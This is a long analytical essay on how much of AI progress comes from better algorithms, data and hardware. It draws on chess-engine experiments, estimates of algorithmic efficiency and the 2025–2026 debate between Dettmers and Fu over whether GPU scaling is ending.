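In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Michael Hippke imitated an old computer by limiting how many positions the chess program Stockfish 8 could examine. This works because a conventional chess program plays better when it examines more positions. He ran about 10,000 games and measured strength in Elo points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%. Kasparov's rating was about 2,850 when Deep Blue beat him.

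Hippke first estimated that a 1994 home computer running Stockfish could have played at Kasparov's level, but he relied on general speed ratings for old processors. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), he used speeds people had measured for Stockfish itself, which moved the date to 1997. The programs actually available at the time didn't play that well on home computers until about 2006, so better software was worth roughly ten years of faster hardware.

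The date is still uncertain. Playing at Kasparov's level requires examining about 83,000 positions per move, according to the figures in the later post. A Pentium from 1995 could examine that many in 13 seconds, and the players in the 1997 match had about three minutes per move. The 1994 date may have been more accurate, provided the old machine had enough memory.

Extra speed also helped Stockfish much less when it was already searching many positions. Halving its search from 17.5 million positions per move lowered its rating by only 14 Elo points. Halving it from 137,000 lowered the rating by 175 points, and halving it from 8,500 lowered it by 335.

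### Old chess programs on new machines

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke tried the opposite swap by running Rebel 6.0, a strong program from the 1990s, on a modern computer against a recent version of Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so he couldn't tell how far behind it was. He then compared two programs closer in strength, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, good home processors became about eight times as fast.

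An eightfold increase in compute gained the old version 189 Elo points. With both versions running at equal speed, the new one was ahead by 379 points on an independent rating list and by 631 in matches between Stockfish versions. Those gaps measure software alone, so total progress is the gap plus the 189 points from hardware, and hardware's share is between a quarter and a third. Hippke gave a higher share, 30–50%, because he divided the 189 points by the software gaps instead of by the totals. Measured in doublings of compute, hardware contributed three and software the equivalent of five.

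Some of the software's gain probably came from hardware too. Since version 12, Stockfish has used a small neural network to evaluate positions, and that network had to be trained on modern machines. The experiment counts only the computing done during play, so it leaves out this training.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a related problem in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). Programmers write for the machines they have, so a new program may beat an old one partly because it makes better use of a big computer. He proposed two matches to separate this from improvement that would have helped on any machine. In one, the old program runs on its original hardware and the new one gets less and less compute until they are equal. In the other, the new program runs on modern hardware and the old one gets more compute until it catches up.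 If the new program needs a hundredth of the old hardware's compute to match the old program, but the old program needs 10,000 times the modern hardware's compute to match the new one, much of the apparent progress is adaptation to bigger computers.

Hippke's results suggest that some of the gains from better algorithms depend on faster hardware. Stockfish's advantage over older programs shrank on the slowest machines. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 1990s Pentium, although neural-network programs can beat conventional ones on modern hardware.

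Go is a more extreme case. One reader told Christiano that KataGo, a neural network program, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core with almost no search. The reader added that older programs can't match it even when they run on large clusters. However, nobody could have trained KataGo's network on the computers of the 1990s.

### The digit network of 1989

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, in *Deep Neural Nets*, made a similar comparison for the network that Yann LeCun and colleagues trained in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes. The network had about 1,000 units and learned from 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels. The original training took three days on a Sun workstation, according to Creative Strategies' *Robots That See, Part 1*.

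Karpathy first rebuilt the network with the old methods and trained it on his laptop. It trained about 3,000 times as fast as the original, in roughly a minute and a half, but the extra speed barely improved its accuracy because the network and the data were the same size. He then kept both sizes fixed and added modern methods, including dropout, slightly shifted copies of the images, and Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Mistakes on the 2,007 test digits fell from 82 to 32, a reduction of about 60%. *深度神经网络*, a Chinese summary of his post, also reports this reduction.

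So someone who had known these methods in 1989 could have got much better results from the same network, but 33 years of ideas removed only about three-fifths of its errors. According to the same summary, datasets and models grew about 100 million times over those years, and most of what newer networks can do depends on that growth. Modern methods such as dropout and altered images also usually require more passes through the data, and each extra pass would have been slow on the Sun workstation.

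### Evidence from other fields

Neil Thompson and colleagues compared historical records of performance and computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). Computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement, depending on the field. They also found that each further gain of roughly the same size required multiplying the computing power.

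These shares are larger than the ones from Hippke's chess experiment, perhaps because the methods differ. If programs improve in the same years that computers get faster, a statistical comparison can attribute to computing power some of the gains that came from better programs. A swap like Hippke's avoids this problem, but it works only if the old programs still run.

SAT-solving is the search for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran 20-year-old solvers on new computers and modern solvers on 20-year-old computers. They concluded that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware to progress in SAT-solving.

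### Compute-equivalent gain

For neural networks, researchers usually measure a better algorithm by its compute-equivalent gain. If L_old(C) is the error that the old algorithm reaches with training compute C, and L_new is the same for the new algorithm, the gain f(C) satisfies

L_old(C) = L_new(C / f(C))

Suppose both algorithms follow the simple scaling law, with the same floor E, so that the error above the floor is K/Cᵃ. If they also have the same exponent a, the gain is a constant:

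f = (K_old / K_new)^(1/a)

If the two algorithms have the same exponent, the new one saves the same factor on a laptop and in a data centre. If the exponents differ, f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − a_old/a_new), so the advantage of the algorithm with the larger exponent grows with the budget.

Most published rates rely on the assumption that the gain is constant at any given date. In computer vision, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* later put the halving time at nine months.

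The best-known figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They fitted a scaling law to results from hundreds of models, assuming that algorithms become steadily more efficient. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, a total gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. The physical compute used for training grew about ten million times over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, algorithms contributed about 38% of the combined gain.

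### Revisions to the 22,000

The 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good algorithms at any given date. In a 2025 note, Parker Whitfill pointed out that this could bias the result, because developers choose how much compute to spend partly based on how well their method works. If a laboratory spends more on a method because it is good, the study attributes some of the method's benefit to compute. The opposite error can occur if a good method lets the laboratory spend less. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho called the criticism potentially devastating and accepted that true progress might be as much as nine times slower than his estimate.

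Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a different method. Tests for language models become too easy within a year or two, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to put every model on one scale of ability. They then assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b represents the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they used three families of Llama models from Meta. The models in a family share their algorithms and data, so differences in ability should come mostly from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

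The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends mostly on k. It is a factor of 5 a year with k from the first Llama family, 4 with k from the second, and 20 with k from Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 differed so much. When they also allow for statistical error, their estimates range from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

Some of the highest estimates measure how quickly developers catch up to an ability that someone has already demonstrated. Aaron Scher looked for the least compute that had reached a fixed level of ability at each date and fitted a line to the results. In his median estimate, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 each year. A line fitted to only a few points can give an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would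 fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's team, 2024 | 3 | 1.5–64, after an update to the data |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 | 2–40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 16 (his overall guess is 20) | 2–200 |

Matching an existing model can also be easier than building the first model with that ability. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of BERT, an earlier Google language model, and took only 3% as much compute to train. But the 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT, which had to be trained before it could be distilled. So even if later models soon match the world's most capable model with much less compute, that doesn't show that the first one could have been trained with much less. Ho and colleagues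 left out distilled models for this reason.

Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI newsletter is that better algorithms bring a gain of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Few of the estimates capture much of the improvement from the further training a model gets after it has learned from text. Researchers don't have enough public data on how much compute developers use for this further training. Learning to work through problems at length seems to have improved the first reasoning models' results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as ten times more training compute would have, though these models also cost more to run.

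Several people have reported rates of algorithmic progress of 3 or 4 times a year. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that these figures agree only by coincidence, so they don't confirm each other. One is for the falling cost of running models, which he thinks is mostly due to distillation, while others are for training.

### How much of it is better data?

GPT-2 came out in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. If algorithms had become 10 times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Many estimates of algorithmic progress count every gain that didn't come from more compute, including gains from better training data.

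In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) thinks most of the progress credited to algorithms came from better data. Developers used to train on barely sorted web pages, and now they filter the text heavily, write some of it with other models and tailor it to the tasks they care about. He sees signs that algorithms have begun to matter more than they did from 2022 to 2024. His examples are DeepSeek's new form of attention, Muon (a new method for updating weights) and the success of training by trial and error. Training by trial and error also required models good enough to earn some rewards from the start.

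In September 2026, Patel and Han directly compared the gains from newer data and newer model designs in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose a published design and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on every combination. The earliest dataset consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The latest was built with a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model. On ten fairly easy tests, the newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7.

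They also found that the two gains were mostly independent. This seems to hold for test scores, but not for compute. If the gains multiplied, together they would cut the compute needed by a factor of 44. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or only a factor of 15 over six years.

Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, far less than commercial models, and careful filtering may help small models most. A small network has little capacity to spare for useless text, while a large one has more and would run short of training data if developers filtered too strictly. Patel and Han also think better designs were valuable mainly because they made large runs possible. A network that becomes unstable when it is large can't make use of a big computer, however efficient it looks on a small one. A compute-equivalent gain measured on small runs doesn't include this benefit.

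### Many small changes and two large ones

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to individual inventions. They replaced one component of a small modern transformer with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

| Newer component | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 times |
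| Way of marking word order (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44 times |
| Rescaling numbers before each step instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| Method for updating weights (AdamW instead of plain gradient descent) | 1.67 times |
| Schedule for the step size | Less than 1.05 times |

They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of network for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory as it goes. The transformer should have been 21.7 times as efficient, based on multiplying the separate gains, but it measured only 7.9 times as efficient. The parts of a network are probably suited to each other, so replacing one with an older part does more harm than that part did in the older network. Studies that test components one at a time and multiply the results will overstate progress.

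The transformer's 7.9-fold advantage over the LSTM applies at an error of 3.4 above the floor. When Gundlach and colleagues lowered the target to 2.5, which takes more compute, the advantage grew to 29-fold. The scaling-law exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so matching a tenfold increase in the transformer's compute takes about a 24-fold increase in the LSTM's (10^(0.093/0.067) ≈ 24), and the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of 2.4. A transformer with components from around 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so the later improvements seem to help by about the same factor at any size.

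The other change that helps more at larger scale corrected earlier advice about how to use extra compute. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of it for a larger network and relatively little for more text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the number of weights and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. A developer who follows the older advice wastes more as compute budgets grow.

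Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's advice | 352 times | 72% |
| Hoffmann's balance of weights and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

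The total gain works out at 2.1 times a year. This total is about 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000, and better data might explain much of the difference. The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the gain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have given only about a 20-fold gain, while computer chips would have improved 32-fold at the usual pace of Moore's law.

### Extrapolating from small models

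The transformers in these experiments had between 1.6 and 29 million weights and the LSTMs had at most 20.5 million, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures require extrapolating to about 100,000 times as much compute.

A small error in the exponents becomes a large error in the total gain over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Their curves fit the measurements very closely, but a close fit to small models doesn't guarantee that large ones follow the same curve. Kaplan's advice was wrong partly because he and his colleagues had studied models that were too small.

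The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because many researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers and almost nobody has done this for LSTMs. With better settings, the LSTM's exponent might improve. Similarly, researchers long thought plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam for training transformers, until one team found settings that nearly closed the gap.

Other evidence gives partial support. The trend gives the transformer a 77-fold advantage if it is extended only to the training budgets of 2017. Ho's team had estimated a 60-fold advantage from historical models, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* put it at 20- to 50-fold for runs of about 10¹⁹ FLOP. A study of speech recognition also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. But several studies of other designs found that changing the network hardly affected the scaling exponent.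 It is fairly likely that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, but the 352-fold figure is much less certain.

More training compute also can't explain all of the progress. Epoch AI notes that models kept improving over the past year even though training compute grew little, so better data or new methods must have contributed.

### Why the two shares can't be fully separated

If an algorithm's advantage grows with compute, its share of the credit for progress depends on whether we count the change in algorithm or the change in compute first. For example, using the fitted curves from the MIT experiments, we can divide the credit in two ways for the progress from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP to a 2017-style transformer trained with 10²² FLOP.

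| Order of changes | Gain from compute | Gain from the transformer | Algorithm's share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add compute, then switch to the transformer | 1,000,000 times | About 1,300 times | 34% |
| Switch to the transformer, then add compute | 1,000,000 times | About 7 times | 12% |

Both accounts correctly describe the same two models. The transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 7 at the small budget and 1,300 at the large one. Most of the larger saving requires both the transformer and the large budget, so crediting that part to either the algorithm or the compute is a matter of convention.

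The same problem affects rates of progress. Suppose developers stopped inventing anything and kept training the same design of transformer, with its network split into experts, on budgets that grew at the historical rate. Its efficiency would appear to improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but would stay at roughly twice that of ordinary transformers. The 63% would come from growth in compute rather than new ideas, so it would end when compute stopped growing.

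This undermines the usual calculation of effective compute. It also means hardware matters more than the 22,000-fold figure suggests, since a limit on compute would limit the benefit of existing ideas and perhaps make better ones harder to recognise. But the ideas still matter. The transformer, for example, can keep far more chips busy at once than an LSTM can, an advantage that a count of operations doesn't measure. Counting only operations makes the transformer look almost dispensable, because an LSTM would need about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the 2023 model in the MIT extrapolation, less than a tenth of what xAI used for Grok 4.

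## Is hardware progress close to a stop?

Tim Dettmers, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and does research at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks hardware progress is close to a stop. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a December 2025 essay, he argues that graphics processors will never again improve by much and that developers have "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego, replied within a week with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu thinks developers waste most of the computing power they already have. He is also a vice-president of Together AI, which sells computing and so gains if people agree with him. The two debated the question in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast, in an episode titled *The End of GPU Scaling?*

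### The argument for a stop

Dettmers first argues that moving data limits computers. A computer has to bring information together before it can combine it, and smaller transistors have improved the combining much more than the moving. He gives the example of a processor's caches, which all use the same kind of memory, but the big ones are slower because they are further from the arithmetic units. He says engineers could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but its memory could never supply data fast enough to use that speed. Google's TPUs partly support his argument, since their peak speed has grown about four times as much as their memory bandwidth. He probably exaggerates when he says that almost all of a chip's area now goes to memory, since arithmetic took up 39% of an early TPU.

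His argument about scaling then goes roughly like this:

1. Each further step in a model's ability takes several times as much computation as the step before.
2. Computation per dollar used to grow exponentially too, so each step cost about the same.
3. Computation per dollar has stopped growing, so each step now costs several times as much as the last.
4. Within a year or two, the next step will be out of reach.

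To support the claim that computation per dollar has stopped growing, he says GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018. Manufacturers then added features that each help only once: 16-bit arithmetic, units that multiply small matrices, high-bandwidth memory (memory chips stacked close to the processor), circuits that copy blocks of data in the background, 8-bit arithmetic and finally 4-bit arithmetic. He argues from his own research on number formats that below 4 bits, designers can save memory only by using more computation, or save computation only by using more memory. Companies can still gain by arranging chips better within a rack, the cabinet that holds them, but he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027. He doesn't expect a new kind of neural network to help much either, because he considers the transformer close to the physical optimum.

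The dates don't quite fit, because half of the features on the list came before the supposed peak. Nvidia's P100 had high-bandwidth memory and fast 16-bit arithmetic in 2016, and its V100 had matrix units in 2017.

A run of one-off features may also be no different from ordinary progress. In the early 2000s, the chip industry's own roadmap predicted that current leaking through idle transistors would soon account for most of a processor's power use. Then manufacturers switched to FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin, which leak far less. An engineer listing the used-up tricks in 2003 would have left out FinFETs. Dettmers can fairly ask what the next feature is, but his list doesn't rule one out.

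His conclusion about AGI also depends on his definition, which requires AGI to do physical work. He thinks robots will have limited impact because data from the physical world costs too much to collect and many of the remaining tasks, such as stitching sleeves onto T-shirts, aren't worth much money. These objections don't apply to a machine that does only intellectual work.

### Do chips still give more for the money?

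Epoch AI's measure of price-performance suits this dispute well because it adjusts for numerical precision. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number and divides by the price in 2025 dollars. At the same price, moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers therefore raises the score only if the chip's speed increases by more than the usual factor of two.

| Chip | Year of release | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
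|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 0.06 |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.64 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1.00 |
| GB200 | 2024 | 1.76 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 2.33 |

Performance per dollar grew tenfold in the four years between the P100 and the A100, or nearly 80% a year. It grew 3.6-fold in the next five years, or about 29% a year. So it has improved much more slowly since the matrix units arrived, but it did not peak in 2018.

The last row overstates the newest chip's improvement because Epoch AI's figure uses the 4-bit speed. By Nvidia's specifications, the GB300 is 1.5 times as fast as the GB200 at 4-bit arithmetic but no faster at 8-bit. At 8 bits the GB300 would score about 1.55, slightly worse value than the GB200. The step between these two chips is the sort of gain Dettmers has in mind. But the growth between the A100 and the GB200 also works out at 29% a year, and it doesn't depend on 4-bit arithmetic.

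Epoch AI also calculated performance per dollar averaged over spending on AI chips in each quarter. This average rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a likely range of 36% to 66%. Some of the increase came from buyers switching to chips that already existed. Growth was also uneven, and in June 2024 the trend would have looked as if it had ended. The average had been rising only 6% a year, but it then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300.

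Dettmers is mostly right about the value of lower precision. Epoch AI found that raw operations per second had grown by only about 20% a year, and that the rest of the improvement came from matrix units and smaller number formats. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed, so going from 32 bits to 4 made chips about eight times faster. Going from 4 bits to 1 would add another factor of four at most, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below 4 bits in practice.

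Price-performance also depends on the seller's profit margin. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 on the scale in the table, about two and a half times the GB300. Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the Nvidia price includes Nvidia's profit. The comparison isn't fair to Nvidia, but it suggests that stronger competition could give buyers much more computation per dollar without any advance in chipmaking.

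### How much better could silicon get?

Energy gives a better idea of the physical limit than price does. For the electronics in present processors, known as CMOS, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the most operations per joule that engineers could ever get. They added up two costs, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

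energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

| Quantity | Best case | Worst case | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, energy lost per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J | Reliable switching takes at least ten times the theoretical minimum |
| N, switches per 4-bit operation | 30 | 3,000 | A bare multiplier has about 300 transistors and switches a tenth of them, but real chips have overheads |
| C, capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | The worst case is today's value, which hardly changed between 2007 and 2022 |
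| L, wire per transistor | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | About 240 nm today |
| V, voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | About 0.7 V today |

Capacitance is the charge a wire stores per volt. The number of switches appears in both terms because each switch charges at least one wire.

If each quantity takes its middle value on a logarithmic scale, the transistors use 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 300 ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires use about the same, which gives roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and his co-authors instead drew many random combinations of values and got a typical result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their result is lower because an operation uses a lot of energy whenever either the transistors or the wires do.

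To compare this with the H100, they assumed that a 16-bit multiplication takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The limit is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 achieves 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for about a 200-fold improvement, with a one-standard-deviation range of 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

Epoch AI reports that leading chips get about 40% more efficient each year. At that rate, chips would take 16 years from the H100's release in 2022 to become 200 times more efficient, and 11 years to become 40 times more efficient. The B200, a Blackwell chip, is already about 60% more efficient than the limit the formula gives when every quantity in the table takes its worst value. That limit is 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, the same as the H100's efficiency, so progress would already have stopped if it were correct.

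However, progress could slow before hardware reaches the limit. Computers doubled their efficiency every 1.5 years until 2000 and about every 2.7 years afterwards. In its 2022 roadmap, the industry expected the spacing between transistor gates to shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, which would shorten the wires by a fifth.

The estimate also has a gap on memory, the limit Dettmers emphasizes most. Ho and colleagues counted mainly the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and assumed they were typical. Fetching a number from a separate memory chip takes far more energy than multiplying it, so a 200-fold saving on multiplication would do little for a program that uses most of its time and energy fetching data. The estimate leaves out technologies that could make fetching more efficient, such as optical links and memory that does its own arithmetic. It also leaves out analogue chips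 and circuits that recover the energy they use. It is therefore good evidence against arithmetic reaching a physical limit by 2027, but much weaker evidence about memory.

Electricity is still a small part of the cost. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running an H100 for five years costs about $3,000, compared with $30,000 for the chip. If chips became ten times cheaper but no more energy-efficient, half the cost would be electricity, and further price cuts would soon stop helping. Most price-performance figures, including Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), leave out running costs, so they would not show this.

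### Fu's unused capacity

According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu estimates that recent large training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, used only about 20% of their chips' computing capacity. When companies run finished models, utilisation is often below 10%. He thinks better software could recover much of the unused capacity, and that few developers have yet taken advantage of 4-bit training.

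The 20% figure is correct, but it depends on which peak speed one divides by. Meta reported 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU for its largest Llama 4 model, trained with 8-bit numbers, in an announcement that Vladimir Nesov quotes in his comments on AI hardware. An H100's 8-bit peak is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, so utilisation was 20%. Measured against the chip's 16-bit peak, it was 39%. A 16-bit run at 39% utilisation would have been just as fast.

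Low utilisation could therefore support either man's argument. Fu sees capacity that programmers have yet to use. Dettmers could answer that the arithmetic units are idle because data can't reach them in time, and that chipmakers keep doubling a peak speed nobody can use. Which argument is stronger depends on how much of this idle time software can remove.

Recent evidence on that question favours Fu. The Decoder reported that in April 2026 results for MLPerf, an industry benchmark, Nvidia made its systems 2.7 times as fast by improving the software on the same hardware. AMD's gain from a new generation of chips was only slightly larger, at 3.1 times.

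Four-bit training also works, at least in the vendor's own tests. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports training a model with 405 billion weights 1.9 times as fast as with 8-bit numbers. The choice of format matters, because a rival 4-bit format needed 36% more training text to reach the same error. If a developer needed all that extra text, a 1.9-fold speedup would shrink to 1.4-fold.

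But these are one-off gains too. Utilisation can't go above 100%, so a developer who starts at 20% can gain at most a factor of five. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so perfect software would give that developer about one year of growth. Fu has shown that developers could keep going for a while if chips stopped improving, which is a weaker claim than the one in the title of his post.

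He also argued that the models of 2025 reflected older chips, because developers had not yet trained on large clusters of the newest ones. This prediction has turned out fairly well. By January 2026, Nvidia's B300, the chip in the GB300, accounted for most of the company's AI revenue, and the H100 for less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, which Nvidia says OpenAI trained on Blackwell chips, followed in September.

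### A hundred times better at what?

The biggest reported gains are in running models. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared Blackwell and older chips across several software packages. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026), an engineer's summary of the benchmark, reports that Blackwell's advantage over a well-tuned H100 system is up to 100 times. By Epoch AI's measure, Blackwell gives about twice as much computation per dollar.

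Both figures can be right because they measure different things. The 100-fold figure is for the most favourable conditions. It includes gains from the move to 4-bit numbers, which the other measure mostly removes, and from fast links that let 72 chips in a rack run one model, so each chip reads fewer weights per token. Much of the cost saving comes from software. With multi-token prediction, a model predicts its own next few tokens instead of relying on a smaller model to do so. On a GB300 rack generating 150 tokens per second for each user, this reduced the cost of a million tokens from about $2.35 to $0.11.

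These gains are a problem for Dettmers's argument because they come largely from moving less data or moving it faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, and its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic 2.6-fold. Agents are programs that work through long tasks by calling a model repeatedly, and they rely heavily on memory and on links between chips. So for each unit of arithmetic capacity, the hardware became about 1.8 times better at a job that depends on moving data.

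Dettmers allowed for this. He called moving key-value caches around one of the most important problems in AI infrastructure, and he expected only rack-level improvements to last until 2026 or 2027. He may still be right that they will run out, but the 100-fold figure shows how much was left to gain at the end of 2025, when he thought little remained.

### Money, memory chips and power

Training compute would have kept growing even if chips had stopped improving in 2018, because most of the growth came from buying more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models has risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplied by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in performance per dollar, that gives about 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. With the same growth in spending but no better chips, training compute would double every 6.6 months instead of every 5.2.

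So the claim that scaling ends soon after chips stop improving also assumes that spending on computing can't keep growing quickly for long. That assumption is plausible. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $640 billion a year after two more years and more than $2.5 trillion after three. Epoch AI also estimates that a 1.1-gigawatt data centre costs about $35 billion. Nesov expects that once a single training system costs around $100 billion, developers won't be able to scale it up much faster than chips improve, unless AI agents become reliable enough to change the economics.

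Even companies that can afford the chips can't always get them. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing. The price of renting an H100 chip rose by about 30% between November and April, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*, although the chip was nearly four years old. The rental price should have fallen if new chips had been plentiful.

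In 2025 the shortage was mainly in high-bandwidth memory and in packaging, the step in which a factory joins the processor to its memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and by April 2026 each said it had sold most of that year's supply. Packaging limited output even though capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all leading AI chips, could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025.

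The processors themselves were easier to get, because AI companies could outbid makers of phones and other products for space in TSMC's factories. Epoch AI expects this to get harder as AI takes a bigger share of the most advanced production. Those factories also depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. A shortage like this delays growth by the years it takes to build factories, but it doesn't limit what a chip can do.

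Power has been less of a constraint than many people expected. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* (2026) reports that the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and that developers can build a gigawatt site in about two years. The largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, that is 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, slightly more than Dettmers once thought a machine would need to match one brain. Meta expects to have a site more than twice as big by January 2028. But energy efficiency and performance per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so chips draw about as much power per dollar as before. Companies that spend four times as much on chips will need roughly four times the electricity.

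The total supply of chips also limits training. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the growth rate of the largest training runs. If both trends continued, the share of the world's new chips used for the largest run would double every year. That share is still small, so this could continue for some time, but developers also need chips to serve paying customers.

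### The forecast after a year

Dettmers suggested that Google's Gemini might be a sign that progress was levelling off. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores about 154 (range 152 to 158) on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many tests. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) and 167 in another edition of the index. That rise of 12 or 13 points in under ten months is slightly faster than the trend of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024.

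So Gemini 3 Pro did not mark a plateau, but that doesn't mean models are close to AGI. In November, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard it sets for employees.

It is also too early to call the forecast wrong. It was for one or two more years of scaling from December 2025, so scaling would end between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. Rapid progress during 2026 is compatible with that. He even wrote that scaling had better deliver more in 2026 and 2027 than it did in 2025.

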